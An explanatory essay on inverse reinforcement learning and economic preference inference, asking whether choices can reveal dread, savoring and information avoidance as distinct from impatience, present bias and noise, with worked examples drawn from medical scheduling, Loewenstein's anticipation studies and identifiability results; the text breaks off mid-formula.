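# Telling savoring, dread and information avoidance apart from impatience, time inconsistency and noise

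## What a preference learner infers, and how expectations can matter in themselves

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from what they choose. Economists use revealed-preference analysis to do this, and machine-learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed sequential behaviour, given an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. A preference learner is any method of either kind. Such methods already work at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

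Drivers mostly care about the trip itself, but in other settings people also care about what they expect. They enjoy the weeks before a holiday, suffer in the days before surgery, and sometimes avoid information they could use. Anticipatory utility is pleasure or pain felt now because of what one expects later; savoring is the pleasant kind and dread the unpleasant kind. It is one form of belief-dependent preferences, in which a person's beliefs affect well-being directly, as well as guiding their actions. A preference learner that doesn't model these feelings has to explain the behaviour as something else, usually impatience, preferences that change over time, or random error.

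A patient must have a painful procedure within the month and can choose the day. The patient has also taken a test for an unrelated condition and can hear the result by phone today or in four weeks. Treatment is the same either way. The patient chooses to have the procedure today and hear the result in four weeks.

Neither half of this is unusual. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) gave 30 people 70 choices each between hypothetical painful dental appointments and told them the timing would not affect their dental health. Fifteen preferred the sooner appointment, 3 preferred the later one, and 12 showed no significant preference. As a group, they accepted more pain in exchange for an earlier appointment. Most participants in the 2015 experiments in *Pain Now or Later* likewise wanted an operation within a day. As for the test result, Offer, Oglanova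 and colleagues (2025) pooled data on more than 564,000 people in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* and found that about 30 percent avoided or delayed medical information, or were likely to. The estimate was 24 percent for diabetes and 40 percent for Huntington's disease, which is incurable, but the margins of error overlap.

There are at least four ways to read "procedure today, result later":

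- Impatience. The patient wants the relief that follows the procedure, and wants it soon. Impatience about the pain alone would work the other way, since someone who cares less about later events should put pain off. It also gives no reason to wait for the result.
- Present bias, which is extra weight on the immediate present and makes people reverse earlier plans. This fits the late result if taking the call is a chore. It fits the early procedure only if the patient foresees the temptation to postpone, and goes today because tomorrow would become next week.
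- Noise. The dates do not matter to the patient, who picks more or less at random. If each choice came down to two dates, one patient in four would land on this combination by chance.
- Dread. Waiting for pain is itself painful, so the patient gets it over with. A bad result would hang over the next four weeks, so the patient puts off hearing it.

*Social discounting of pain* uses "dread" as a label for choosing the sooner pain, whatever the reason. By that definition, the patient shows dread. The four readings are competing explanations only if "dread" means the feeling.

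### What the learner assumes

IRL takes its ingredients from reinforcement learning. A state s describes the situation: what day it is, whether the procedure has happened, whether the patient has the condition. An action a is something the person can do in that state, such as booking today. The reward r(s, a) is a number for how good the moment is for the person, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. The discount factor δ is the weight kept per period, so a reward t periods away counts δᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The person tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

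r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner observes the behaviour that the policy produces, but not the reward. In the standard problem, as Kang (2026) sets it out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, the data consist only of states, actions and next states.

Economists often write the same sum with a discount rate ρ, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ). *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces it to an article Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier writers had explained choices over time by many different motives. William Stanley Jevons and his son Herbert held that people care only about how they feel now, and put off enjoyment only when looking forward to it is pleasant enough. Samuelson's formula combined all these motives into one number, although he called it "completely arbitrary"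 to assume that people maximise such a sum. Frederick and colleagues therefore separate time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later event, from time preference, which is a preference for having utility sooner. A discount rate estimated from choices can reflect much besides time preference.

Discounting by δᵗ is the only kind of discounting under which plans never reverse merely because time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of a reversal under hyperbolic discounting, which puts weight 1/(1 + t) on a reward t steps away. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. At the outset the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership.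 Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

The last ingredient is an allowance for erratic choice. Write Q(s, a) for the value of an action, meaning its reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. Boltzmann noise is the assumption that the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with that value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

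σ sets how noisy the person's choices are. If one of two options is better by one unit, the person takes it 73 percent of the time when σ is 1 and 88 percent when σ is 0.5. If the options are equally good, the person picks each half the time, whatever σ is. The assumption is still common; for instance, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses it to infer people's preferences from demonstrations.

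"Noise" need not mean error, though. Econometricians derive the formula from private shocks, such as a passing mood that the patient knows about and the observer does not. IRL researchers often derive it from a built-in bonus for varied behaviour. Kang proves that, with matching scales, the two derivations give identical choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions could distinguish a patient whose mood shifts from one who likes variety. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from human feedback, argues separately that one fixed noise setting is inadequate because people's departures from their preferences follow patterns.

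### What choices can and cannot single out

The same difficulty affects impatience and dread. Suppose the procedure brings 20 units of pain and, straight afterwards, 30 units of relief, for a net value of 10. Let the anticipation weight κ be the strength of dread per week of waiting, relative to the pain itself. Here are two accounts of the patient's choice between today and four weeks from now:

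- Impatience only (δ = 0.9 per week, κ = 0): today 10, in four weeks 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56.
- Dread only (δ = 1, κ = 0.043): today 10, in four weeks 10 − 4 × 0.043 × 20 = 6.56.

With σ at 2, both accounts predict that the patient picks today 85 percent of the time. They are observationally equivalent for this kind of data, meaning that they predict the same choices throughout such data, so asking a million identical patients the same question would not tell them apart. An explanation is identified if ideal, unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Neither account is identified by this kind of data.

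Other kinds of data might distinguish dread from impatience. For example, a date two weeks away is worth 8.10 to the patient under impatience and 8.28 under dread. This gap is small, and it disappears if the learner can fit a discount curve of any shape, since weights of 0.828 at two weeks and 0.656 at four weeks reproduce the dread account exactly. But that curve no longer has the form δᵗ, so the learner would infer changing preferences in a patient who ranks the dates the same way every day.

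The accounts' predictions differ more if a better anaesthetic halves the pain to 10, which makes the procedure worth 20 on balance. The chance of going today rises to 97 percent for an impatient patient, who now has more to gain from it, but drops to 70 percent for a dreading patient, who has less to fear from the wait. A clinic that had fitted the wrong account to its old records would therefore predict a change in the wrong direction, even if the fit was perfect.

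Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can always fit the observed behaviour perfectly by setting the reward equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, even though this reward may differ from the true one. Their survey describes a family of such rewards that arise through potential shaping, which changes a reward function without changing the behaviour it produces in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong reward can be harmless to someone who only wants to imitate a person, but someone who wants to know the person's preferences needs the right one.

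All this assumes that the learner has the right rule linking reward to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that little research has examined what happens when the rule is wrong. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines the more basic question of whether behaviour can reveal a person's bias at all.

### News that changes nothing except beliefs

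An information structure, or signal, gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) includes a medical test example that fits the patient's case well. One person in 100 has the condition, and the test is positive for 95 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who do not.

The patient's prior, the probability before any message, is 1 percent. Now picture 10,000 such patients. Of the 100 who have the condition, 95 test positive. Of the 9,900 who do not, 495 test positive as well. So a positive result leaves a posterior, the probability after the message, of 95/590, or 16.1 percent. The remaining 9,410 patients test negative, and 5 of them have the condition, which makes the posterior 0.05 percent. Weight each posterior by how often it occurs:

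0.059 × 16.1% + 0.941 × 0.05% = 1%

Under Bayes' rule, the average posterior equals the prior for every signal, because sorting the 10,000 people into two groups does not change how many of them are ill. Liang explains the intuition by asking why, if you expect more information to change your mind, you haven't changed it already.

Fear of bad news is therefore an incomplete explanation for wanting the result late. If dread were proportional to the probability of illness, hearing the result today would leave expected dread over the next four weeks unchanged. A positive result would multiply the dread by 16, but only 6 patients in 100 get one, and nearly all the others would feel almost none. If a negative result brings complete relief, waiting reduces expected dread only when a 16 percent risk feels more than about 17 times as bad as a 1 percent risk. So explaining the late result by dread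 requires an assumption about how feelings vary with probability, which explaining the early procedure by dread does not.

The instrumental value of information is the gain from being able to choose a better action. If doctors treated only patients whose risk exceeded 10 percent, a positive result would change the treatment and the test would have instrumental value. Our patient gets the same treatment regardless, so the test's instrumental value is zero. Wanting or avoiding information that cannot change any action is an intrinsic information preference. Offer and colleagues recount that James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that he not learn about a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. The standard economic view does not allow for intrinsic information preferences. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) explain in *Information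 Avoidance* that, under this view, information is worth having only to the extent that it leads to better decisions, and a person can freely ignore useless information.

A reward defined only on states of the world cannot express Watson's wish, because the patient's health and treatment follow the same course whether the call comes today or in four weeks. The rewards are the same in every period, so the date of the news has no value at any discount factor. With Boltzmann noise, the model then gives each date a probability of one half. A single patient's choice of "in four weeks" could be put down to chance, but if nine patients in ten choose it, no values of δ and σ fit their choices.

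A simple fix is to let the reward depend on the action and attach a bonus to the words "in four weeks". This fits the choice but gives no reason to expect the bonus to change with the odds of bad news. To predict such a change, the learner has to include the patient's beliefs in the state and let the reward depend on them.

A scheduling assistant that mistook this patient's dread for impatience would find the earliest appointment, which the patient would welcome, but it would also pass on the test result as soon as the laboratory had it, which the patient asked it not to do. If it inferred present bias instead, it might add cancellation penalties for someone who never meant to cancel. If it treated the requests as noise, it would book whatever dates suited the clinic. Golman and colleagues hold that the pleasure and pain people take in their beliefs are a legitimate part of their welfare.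 On that view, each of these errors makes the patient worse off even when the medical outcome is the same.

Overriding what people ask for has its own danger, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* calls paternalism. An assistant that infers dread too readily would withhold results from patients who said "later" only because they were busy that afternoon.

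## The case for impatience, changing preferences and noise

There is a serious case for leaving feelings about the future out of the reward and defining it only over actions and states of the world. A learner then explains oddly timed choices with a discount factor, a present-bias parameter if people reverse their plans, and a noise parameter for whatever remains. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice, and IRL researchers independently developed nearly the same mathematics.

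If impatience, changing preferences and noise are enough to explain people's choices, two or three parameters cover every decision a person makes about time. Dread and savoring would need more parameters, since someone may dread injections, not mind paperwork and savor some holidays more than others. Extra parameters also make a model harder to refute. A model that uses the same discount factor, δ, for dentist visits, pensions and parking fines can be refuted by showing that people discount them at different rates.

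The computation is also manageable. Exact methods solve a system with one equation per state, and Rawat and Rust explain that the work grows with the cube of the number of states. If a patient may or may not have each of two medical conditions, there are four states of the world. If the reward also depends on how likely the patient thinks each condition is, and the learner tracks each probability on a grid of 100 points, there are 10,000 belief states, and the work rises from 64 units to a trillion. Neural networks can approximate the values without a grid, but researchers then have to take special care to ensure that the calculation converges.

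Rawat and Rust also cite successful uses of the approach besides the Google Maps project. An early IRL model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in data held back for testing. Another example comes from Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences and simulated other tax policies. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and reduced emissions. These results are good evidence that the method works, but anticipation probably matters little in these settings, so they are weak evidence about patients who hate waiting.

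### What choice probabilities pin down

Under Boltzmann noise, dividing the probability of one action by the probability of another cancels the denominator they share. Taking logarithms leaves

σ log[π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

So choices show only how much better one action is than another in the same state, in units of σ. With three states and two actions, there are six rewards to find. The data give only three independent choice probabilities, one per state, because the two probabilities in each state sum to one. There are more unknowns than equations, even if the learner already knows δ, σ and the transition rule.

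The three missing numbers correspond to potential shaping. Pick any number h(s) for each state, and change the reward to

r(s, a) + δE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. Each step adds the discounted h of the state the person enters, and the following step subtracts it again. Over a whole sequence everything cancels except −h(s) for the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. All the values in a state move by the same amount, so the choices stay put. As Kang sets out, this is the only ambiguity left once δ and the transition rule are known: two rewards that produce the same choices always differ by some h.

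This matters for dread because shaping can make a painful wait appear or disappear. Suppose a patient with δ = 0.9 per week can have a procedure now, wait a week and decide again, or decline for good. These two rewards differ by shaping, with h = 10 while the patient is undecided and 0 afterwards:

| Reward | Have the procedure | Wait a week | Decline for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable procedure | 10 | 0 | 0 |
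| Painful wait | 0 | −1 | −10 |

Under "valuable procedure", the patient gains 10 from being treated and does not mind waiting. Under "painful wait", the untreated condition causes 1 unit of pain every week, and the procedure only stops the pain. Declining then means living with the pain forever, which adds up to −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Under both rewards, going now is better than going next week by 1 and better than declining by 10. The learner therefore cannot tell whether the wait hurts from choices among these options, however many it observes.

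The usual remedy is to assume that the reward of one action, called the anchor, is known in every state. The anchor was replacing the engine in John Rust's model of bus maintenance, and stopping reading in a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe. Kang's proof that an anchor is enough also gives a method for recovering the other rewards. Suppose that in a given week 60 percent of undecided patients have the procedure, 35 percent wait and 5 percent decline. Let σ be 2 and let the reward for declining be 0.

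1. The choice shares give the differences in value. Having the procedure is worth 2 × log(60/5) = 4.97 more than declining, and waiting is worth 2 × log(35/5) = 3.89 more. Since declining is worth 0, these are also the values themselves.
2. The anchor's share gives the value of being undecided, which is −2 × log(0.05) = 5.99. This is higher than the value of any single option because the patient can pick whatever suits them that week.
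3. Subtracting the future leaves the rewards. The procedure ends the matter, so its reward is 4.97. Waiting leads back to being undecided a week later, so its reward is 3.89 − 0.9 × 5.99 = −1.50.

So the wait hurts these patients by 1.5 a week, provided that declining really is worth 0.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't rule out any preferences that the choices could reveal. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous, because a reward with the wrong anchor still fits the choices perfectly but can give wrong predictions about new situations. For example, the two rewards in the table give different predictions if the condition starts to clear up by itself, with a 50 percent chance each week. Under "painful wait", planning to go next week instead of now still lowers the patient's total reward by 1. Under "valuable procedure", the loss rises from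 1 to 10 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, because a patient who recovers misses a procedure worth 10. A learner that anchored declining at 0 when the truth was −10 would predict that many patients would hurry to have the procedure before they recovered.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) loosens the requirement by letting the learner fix the average reward across several actions instead of the reward of one. That average might come from separate records of how patients fared under standard care. Watching the same people in a sufficiently different environment can also narrow down the reward. Both approaches require information beyond one set of choices.

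### Can choices reveal the discount factor?

The recipe assumed δ = 0.9. With δ = 0.65, the reward for waiting is 3.89 − 0.65 × 5.99 = 0, and with δ = 0.99 it is −2.04. So the same clinic records fit both very impatient people who do not mind the wait and very patient people who hate it.

The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the general result in 2002 that, for any discount factor of at least 0 and below 1, some reward fits the choices exactly. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that researchers therefore usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, or assume a functional form that happens to determine it. They also point out that, without further assumptions, no data on states and choices could refute the model. This weakens the argument from few parameters. δ and σ are only two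 numbers, but even with an anchor the reward has as many free numbers as there are choice probabilities to fit, so it can be adjusted to remove any misfit.

A change in a person's future that leaves their present alone helps show how much they care about the future. Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance scheme. People in the data paid 25 percent of their drug costs while their yearly spending was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost up to $5,726. Someone who looks ahead cuts back as they get close to the $2,510 threshold, while someone who ignores the future buys as before until they reach it. If a prescription does the same good whether a person has spent more or less than $2,000 that year, slower buying near the threshold must come from concern about later bills.

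Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord prove that in general it does not identify a single discount factor, though many have assumed it does. It leaves a set of separate values, only finitely many of which are not close to 1. In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data. More than one value can fit because a given response to the future can come from caring a little about a large change in prospects or a lot about a small one, and the size of the change itself depends on the discount factor.

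Magnac and Thesmar earlier obtained a single value from a different restriction, which requires a comparison between whole sequences of choices to have the same result in two situations. Abbring and Daljord find it hard to think of real cases that would satisfy it. Their own restriction does give a single value in stopping problems, where an action ends the decision problem, and in renewal problems, where an action resets it, as replacing an engine does.

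The patient's decision about the procedure is a stopping problem. Suppose the clinic announced that the procedure would be more painful from next month, and the announcement didn't change how waiting felt. We could infer δ from the patients' reactions.

Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) show in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that knowing the shape of the payoffs, for instance that they rise with some quantity at a diminishing rate, can be enough to identify the discount factor without an anchor action. But it is hard to identify without knowledge of the noise. Abbring and Daljord note that if the private shocks may follow almost any distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 is possible again.

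### When plans reverse

So far the patient's plans have been consistent. If present bias makes them reverse, the learner also has to decide what people expect of their future selves. In the gym example of Skalse and Abate, joining and then exercising is worth 1 at the outset, but exercising is worth −1 once the person is at the gym. They distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A resolute agent sticks to the original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
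- A naïve agent makes a new plan at every step without expecting to change it, so it buys the membership and goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, which would waste the 1 unit that membership costs, so it never joins.

Under exponential discounting, all three do the same thing.

Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise and prove (Theorems 6 and 7) that the choices of sophisticated and naïve agents determine the reward up to a form of potential shaping adapted to each kind of agent. This ambiguity is worse than the one left by ordinary shaping, which never changes which plan is best for a person with that δ, because the adapted form can change what the person would want if their preferences were consistent.

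The gym can illustrate this. Here are two rewards for a naïve agent that gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + t):

| Reward | Buy membership | Exercise | Afterwards | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to get fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes joining | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Under both rewards, buying the membership beats staying at home by 1. At the gym, going home beats exercising by 1, since −16 + 30/2 and 0 − 2/2 both equal −1. The choice probabilities are therefore identical, and the records of the person who wants to get fit and the person who likes joining would look the same. But to a consistent planner with δ = 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 under the first person's reward and 0 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.8 under the second's. An app that nagged its users to exercise would help the first person and annoy the second.

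Theorem 8 shows that the problem is general. For any two discount functions that differ somewhere within the longest possible episode, there is an environment in which every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under the other. Theorem 9 extends this to nearly every environment that eventually ends, as long as the two functions discount a one-step delay differently. The hyperbolic agent at the gym halves a reward's value after one step, so its choices don't determine what a consistent planner would do at any δ other than 0.5.

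Both theorems also cover resolute agents, and they apply even when the learner knows exactly how the person discounts. But they guarantee only that a misleading reward exists. A learner that starts from sensible assumptions about why people join gyms may well avoid it.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to build in such assumptions. Its learner started with a prior over a person's utilities, beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and noise, and over whether the person was naïve or sophisticated. It then updated that prior using short walks through a grid of places to eat.

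In one episode, a woman heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The learner infers that she is either very erratic or naïve, with a moderate long-run preference for the café. In another episode, a woman takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated agent would to escape temptation. If a noodle shop on that route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

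Evans and colleagues also gave the learner three episodes in which the same person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A learner whose model left out time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, and could explain the café trip only as noise.

Since nobody can directly observe a person's true utilities, Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is close to an even split, so it only weakly supports the learner's answer. The comparison is better evidence that people readily explain behaviour by temptation and false beliefs rather than just counting choices.

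Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) then showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* how much such a method depends on its starting assumptions. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is the rule, including any biases, that turns rewards into behaviour. If the planner can be any rule, every reward fits every behaviour, because the planner could produce that behaviour regardless of the reward.

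The natural reply is to prefer the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, because the simplest pairs include absurd ones:

- The person cares about nothing, and their planner just produces the behaviour that the learner observed.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they do, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.

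Any sensible account of a person has an opposite of about the same complexity, with both the reward and the planner reversed. For example, a patient who avoids pain could hate it, or could love it and reliably pick the option they like least.

Part of this argument is informal. It relies on a "reasonable" programming language for measuring complexity, and the claim that sensible accounts are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. But the mirror image alone shows that simplicity cannot be the only guide. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which observation alone cannot supply. Requiring δᵗ and Boltzmann noise is such an assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to a learner that uses them, but their simplicity doesn't prove that the assumption is right.

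Later work measured how much a wrong assumption harms reward inference. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known rewards and biases, so inferred rewards could be checked against the true ones. Much of the testing used small random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. Modelling the right type of bias helped even when the learner assumed the wrong strength.

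A biased person could be more informative than a rational one if the learner modelled the bias correctly. In a driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. The biases Chan and colleagues studied included short-sightedness, optimism and hyperbolic discounting, but not dread. However, a patient who hurries towards pain could also reveal something about how bad the pain is, if the learner knows about dread.

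### What such a learner does with dread

Suppose a patient faces 20 units of pain with no relief afterwards, much like the dental appointments in Story and colleagues' study. With δ = 1 and κ = 0.043 per week, the disutility is 20 if the pain comes today and 20 × (1 + 4 × 0.043) = 23.4 if it comes in four weeks, so the patient prefers to have it today. A learner whose model includes discounting, present bias and noise, but not dread, can account for this preference in several ways.

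The learner can try to explain the patient's choices by changing the discount function. It would have to give pain four weeks away a weight of 1.17, but Abbring and Daljord's model allows only discount factors below 1, and Skalse and Abate's discount functions never exceed 1. If the learner removes this limit and applies the same weight to money, it will predict that the patient would rather be paid later.

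When relief follows the pain, the weight falls below 1 and varies with how severe the pain is. In the earlier example with relief, the weight at four weeks is 0.66. An anaesthetic that halves the pain raises it to 0.91, so the patient appears more far-sighted. Savoring can also distort the discount function and be mistaken for present bias.

Another response is to raise the noise. Suppose the researchers fix δ at the customary 0.95, here per week. The learner then discounts the later pain to 20 × 0.95⁴ = 16.3, so the early date the patient prefers comes out 3.7 units worse than the later one. More noise makes the early choice less surprising, but never more likely than not. If the same σ covers the patient's other decisions, raising it also makes the learner predict that pain has less effect on which procedure the patient chooses.

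The learner can also wrongly infer a reward for acting early, or a penalty for every week that the procedure is pending. In the example with relief, a penalty of 0.86 a week reproduces the dreading patient's choices exactly. But the penalty stays at 0.86 a week when the anaesthetic is introduced, so the learner does not predict that fewer of these patients will go today. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, a reward inferred with the wrong model of how a person decides may not be that person's actual reward.

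Dread makes even the clinic's announcement an unreliable way to infer δ. The method works only if waiting feels the same before and after the patient hears that the procedure will hurt more next month. A patient who dreads the procedure feels worse as soon as they hear the news. The learner attributes the whole reaction to concern for the future and infers a δ that is too high.

A learner can keep rewards on world states and still account for dread by letting the weekly penalty depend on how painful the scheduled procedure will be, since the appointment and the anaesthetic are both facts about the world. In this example, that reproduces dread completely, using a parameter equivalent to κ. The same approach doesn't work for the date of the test result, because that date changes only the patient's beliefs.

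## The case for savoring and dread as utility

Another approach is to count expectations as part of what people consume. Someone who books a summer holiday in January gets two weeks at the beach and six months of looking forward to them, and both count in the sum the person maximises. The idea is older than Samuelson's formula. Jeremy Bentham listed the pleasures and pains of anticipation among the ingredients of utility in 1789. Herbert Jevons wrote in 1905 that the pleasure of expecting a holiday is greater for a longer or better holiday, and grows faster and faster as departure approaches.

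### What students would pay for a delayed kiss

Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, revived the idea and turned it into a model. The paper starts with a survey of 30 undergraduates, who gave the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid five outcomes, either immediately or after a delay. The instructions told them to treat every outcome as certain. The table shows the average payment as a fraction of what they would pay if there were no delay:

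| Outcome | 3 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a kiss from a film star of their choice | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.78 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| Avoid a 110-volt shock | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.84 |
| Avoid losing $1,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Avoid losing $4 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Gain $4 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The values in the money rows fall with delay, as they should under any discount factor below 1, but those in the kiss and shock rows do not. On average, the students would pay 78 percent more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one, and 84 percent more to avoid a shock in ten years than to avoid an immediate one. Loewenstein suggests that money behaves differently because people can save and borrow, so the date of a payment need not affect when they enjoy it.

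The survey was small and the payments were hypothetical. The figure for a kiss in three days has a standard error of 0.49, so the survey does not establish which day is best, and a few enthusiastic respondents could account for much of the rise. But Loewenstein chose the kiss partly to rule out other reasons for waiting. Three days allow hardly more preparation than one, and a kiss from a film star is as scarce today as it is later in the week. Experiments with real shocks gave results similar to the survey's, and in one of them rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one.

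Loewenstein also asked 37 people what immediate payment they would want for cleaning hamster cages for three hours. They wanted $30 on average to do it in the coming week and $37 to do it in a year. Discounting predicts that people would ask for less to do it in a year, but only two did. Dread would make people ask for more, though part of the extra $7 may be compensation for committing to a date so far ahead.

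### How the model works

Let U be the utility of a brief event, such as the kiss, at time T. In continuous time, a discount rate of ρ gives a feeling t days away the weight e^(−ρt). While waiting, the person savors the event, and the feeling is stronger when the event is closer. With T − t days to go, savoring is worth κUe^(−φ(T−t)) per day. The anticipation weight κ depends on how vividly the person can imagine this particular event. The fading rate φ describes the person, and someone with a low φ enjoys or fears even distant events. (Loewenstein writes α for κ and δ for φ.)

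Discounting the savoring at each moment and adding it up over the wait gives the total value of the delayed event:

V(T) = Ue^(−ρT) + [κU/(φ − ρ)] × (e^(−ρT) − e^(−φT))

The left-hand term is the utility of the event itself, and the rest is the utility of savoring it. If ρ and φ are both close to zero, the formula is approximately U(1 + κT), the expression used earlier for the dreading patient's disutility.

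Suppose that U is 100, ρ is 0.05 per day, φ is 0.5 and κ is 0.2. Having the event now is worth 100, and having it after one day is worth 110. The best delay is about 2.5 days, when the event contributes 88 and the savoring 26, for a total of about 115. With longer delays, the extra discounting outweighs the extra savoring, and the total falls to 100 at about 7 days, 87 at 10 days and 32 at 30 days.

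Whether any delay is worthwhile depends on the slope of V at T = 0, which is U(κ − ρ). The first moment of waiting lowers the value by ρU through discounting and raises it by κU through savoring, so delay helps only if κ exceeds ρ. Fading doesn't matter at T = 0 because the event is too close for the feeling to have faded. If κ were 0.04, the person would want the event immediately.

Longer events are less worth delaying because delay postpones the whole event, while its later days are too distant to savor much. With the original numbers, the person would delay an event lasting up to about ten days, but not one lasting two weeks.

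For a painful event, the signs reverse. If U is −100, the value is −100 today, −115 in 2.5 days and −32 in 30 days. A patient who must go within the week goes today, but one who can wait a month waits. Loewenstein describes people who put off the dentist for as long as they can and then, when a reminder card arrives, ask for the first available appointment. A patient who must have the procedure within a month and chooses today would need a lower discount rate. At ρ = 0.005, the value in 30 days is −121, which is worse than −100 today.

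A learner that ignores anticipation would also get the discount rate wrong in this example. The true rate is 5 percent a day, but the learner would infer −5.5 percent from the value at 2.5 days, 1.4 percent from the value at 10 days and 3.8 percent from the value at 30 days. The estimates are always too low, and they rise with delay, whereas under hyperbolic discounting they would fall. Frederick and colleagues add that if dread is usually stronger than savoring, people will seem to discount losses less than gains. The students seemed to discount losing $4 less than gaining $4.

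Anticipating one event can also change the best date for another. When Loewenstein offered 37 undergraduates a French dinner this weekend or next, 84 percent chose next weekend. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the third weekend, 57 percent chose to have the French dinner this weekend. At least 15 of the 37 must have switched. A discounted sum cannot explain this, because the lobster dinner adds the same amount to both options. Loewenstein explains it by assuming that extra pleasure counts for less when a person already has some. The lobster dinner already gives people something to look forward to on the second weekend, so the French dinner adds more on the first.

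### Anticipation that changes the event

In these examples, savoring adds utility without changing the event itself. Baucells and Bellezza (2016), in *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall*, argue that waiting also changes how the event feels. In their model, people get used to an event by imagining it, then judge the event against what they have got used to. Suppose a restaurant dinner would score 80 out of 100 as a complete surprise. If the person adapts by 5 percent a day, a week of imagining the dinner lowers its score on the night to 80 × e^(−0.35) = 56. The memory of it is also weaker. The best wait is therefore shorter than the one that gives the most savoring, and for some events it is zero, so a surprise would be best.

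The model also implies that excitement follows a U shape during the wait, starting high when people hear the news, falling as they get used to it, and rising again as the date approaches. Baucells and Bellezza surveyed 373 people who had signed up for an obstacle race. Of those in the first third of their wait, 88 percent rated their excitement at 6 or 7 out of 7, compared with 70 percent in the middle third and 81 percent in the last. This fits the U shape, but each person answered only once, so the pattern might partly reflect differences between early and late entrants.

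The model also changes the advice for painful events. A patient may do best to get the pain over with, to delay it as long as possible, or to wait a moderate time. A moderate wait lets the patient get used to the idea and leaves a weaker memory. So a learner that sees a patient choose a date two weeks away cannot conclude that the patient feels no dread. But Baucells and Bellezza note that their model predicts choices only if people can foresee these feelings and take them into account.

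### Feelings about things that may not happen

Many feelings about the future come from not knowing what will happen. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the theory of choice under uncertainty to cover them. With two periods, a simple version is

value = a(p) + E[u(z)]

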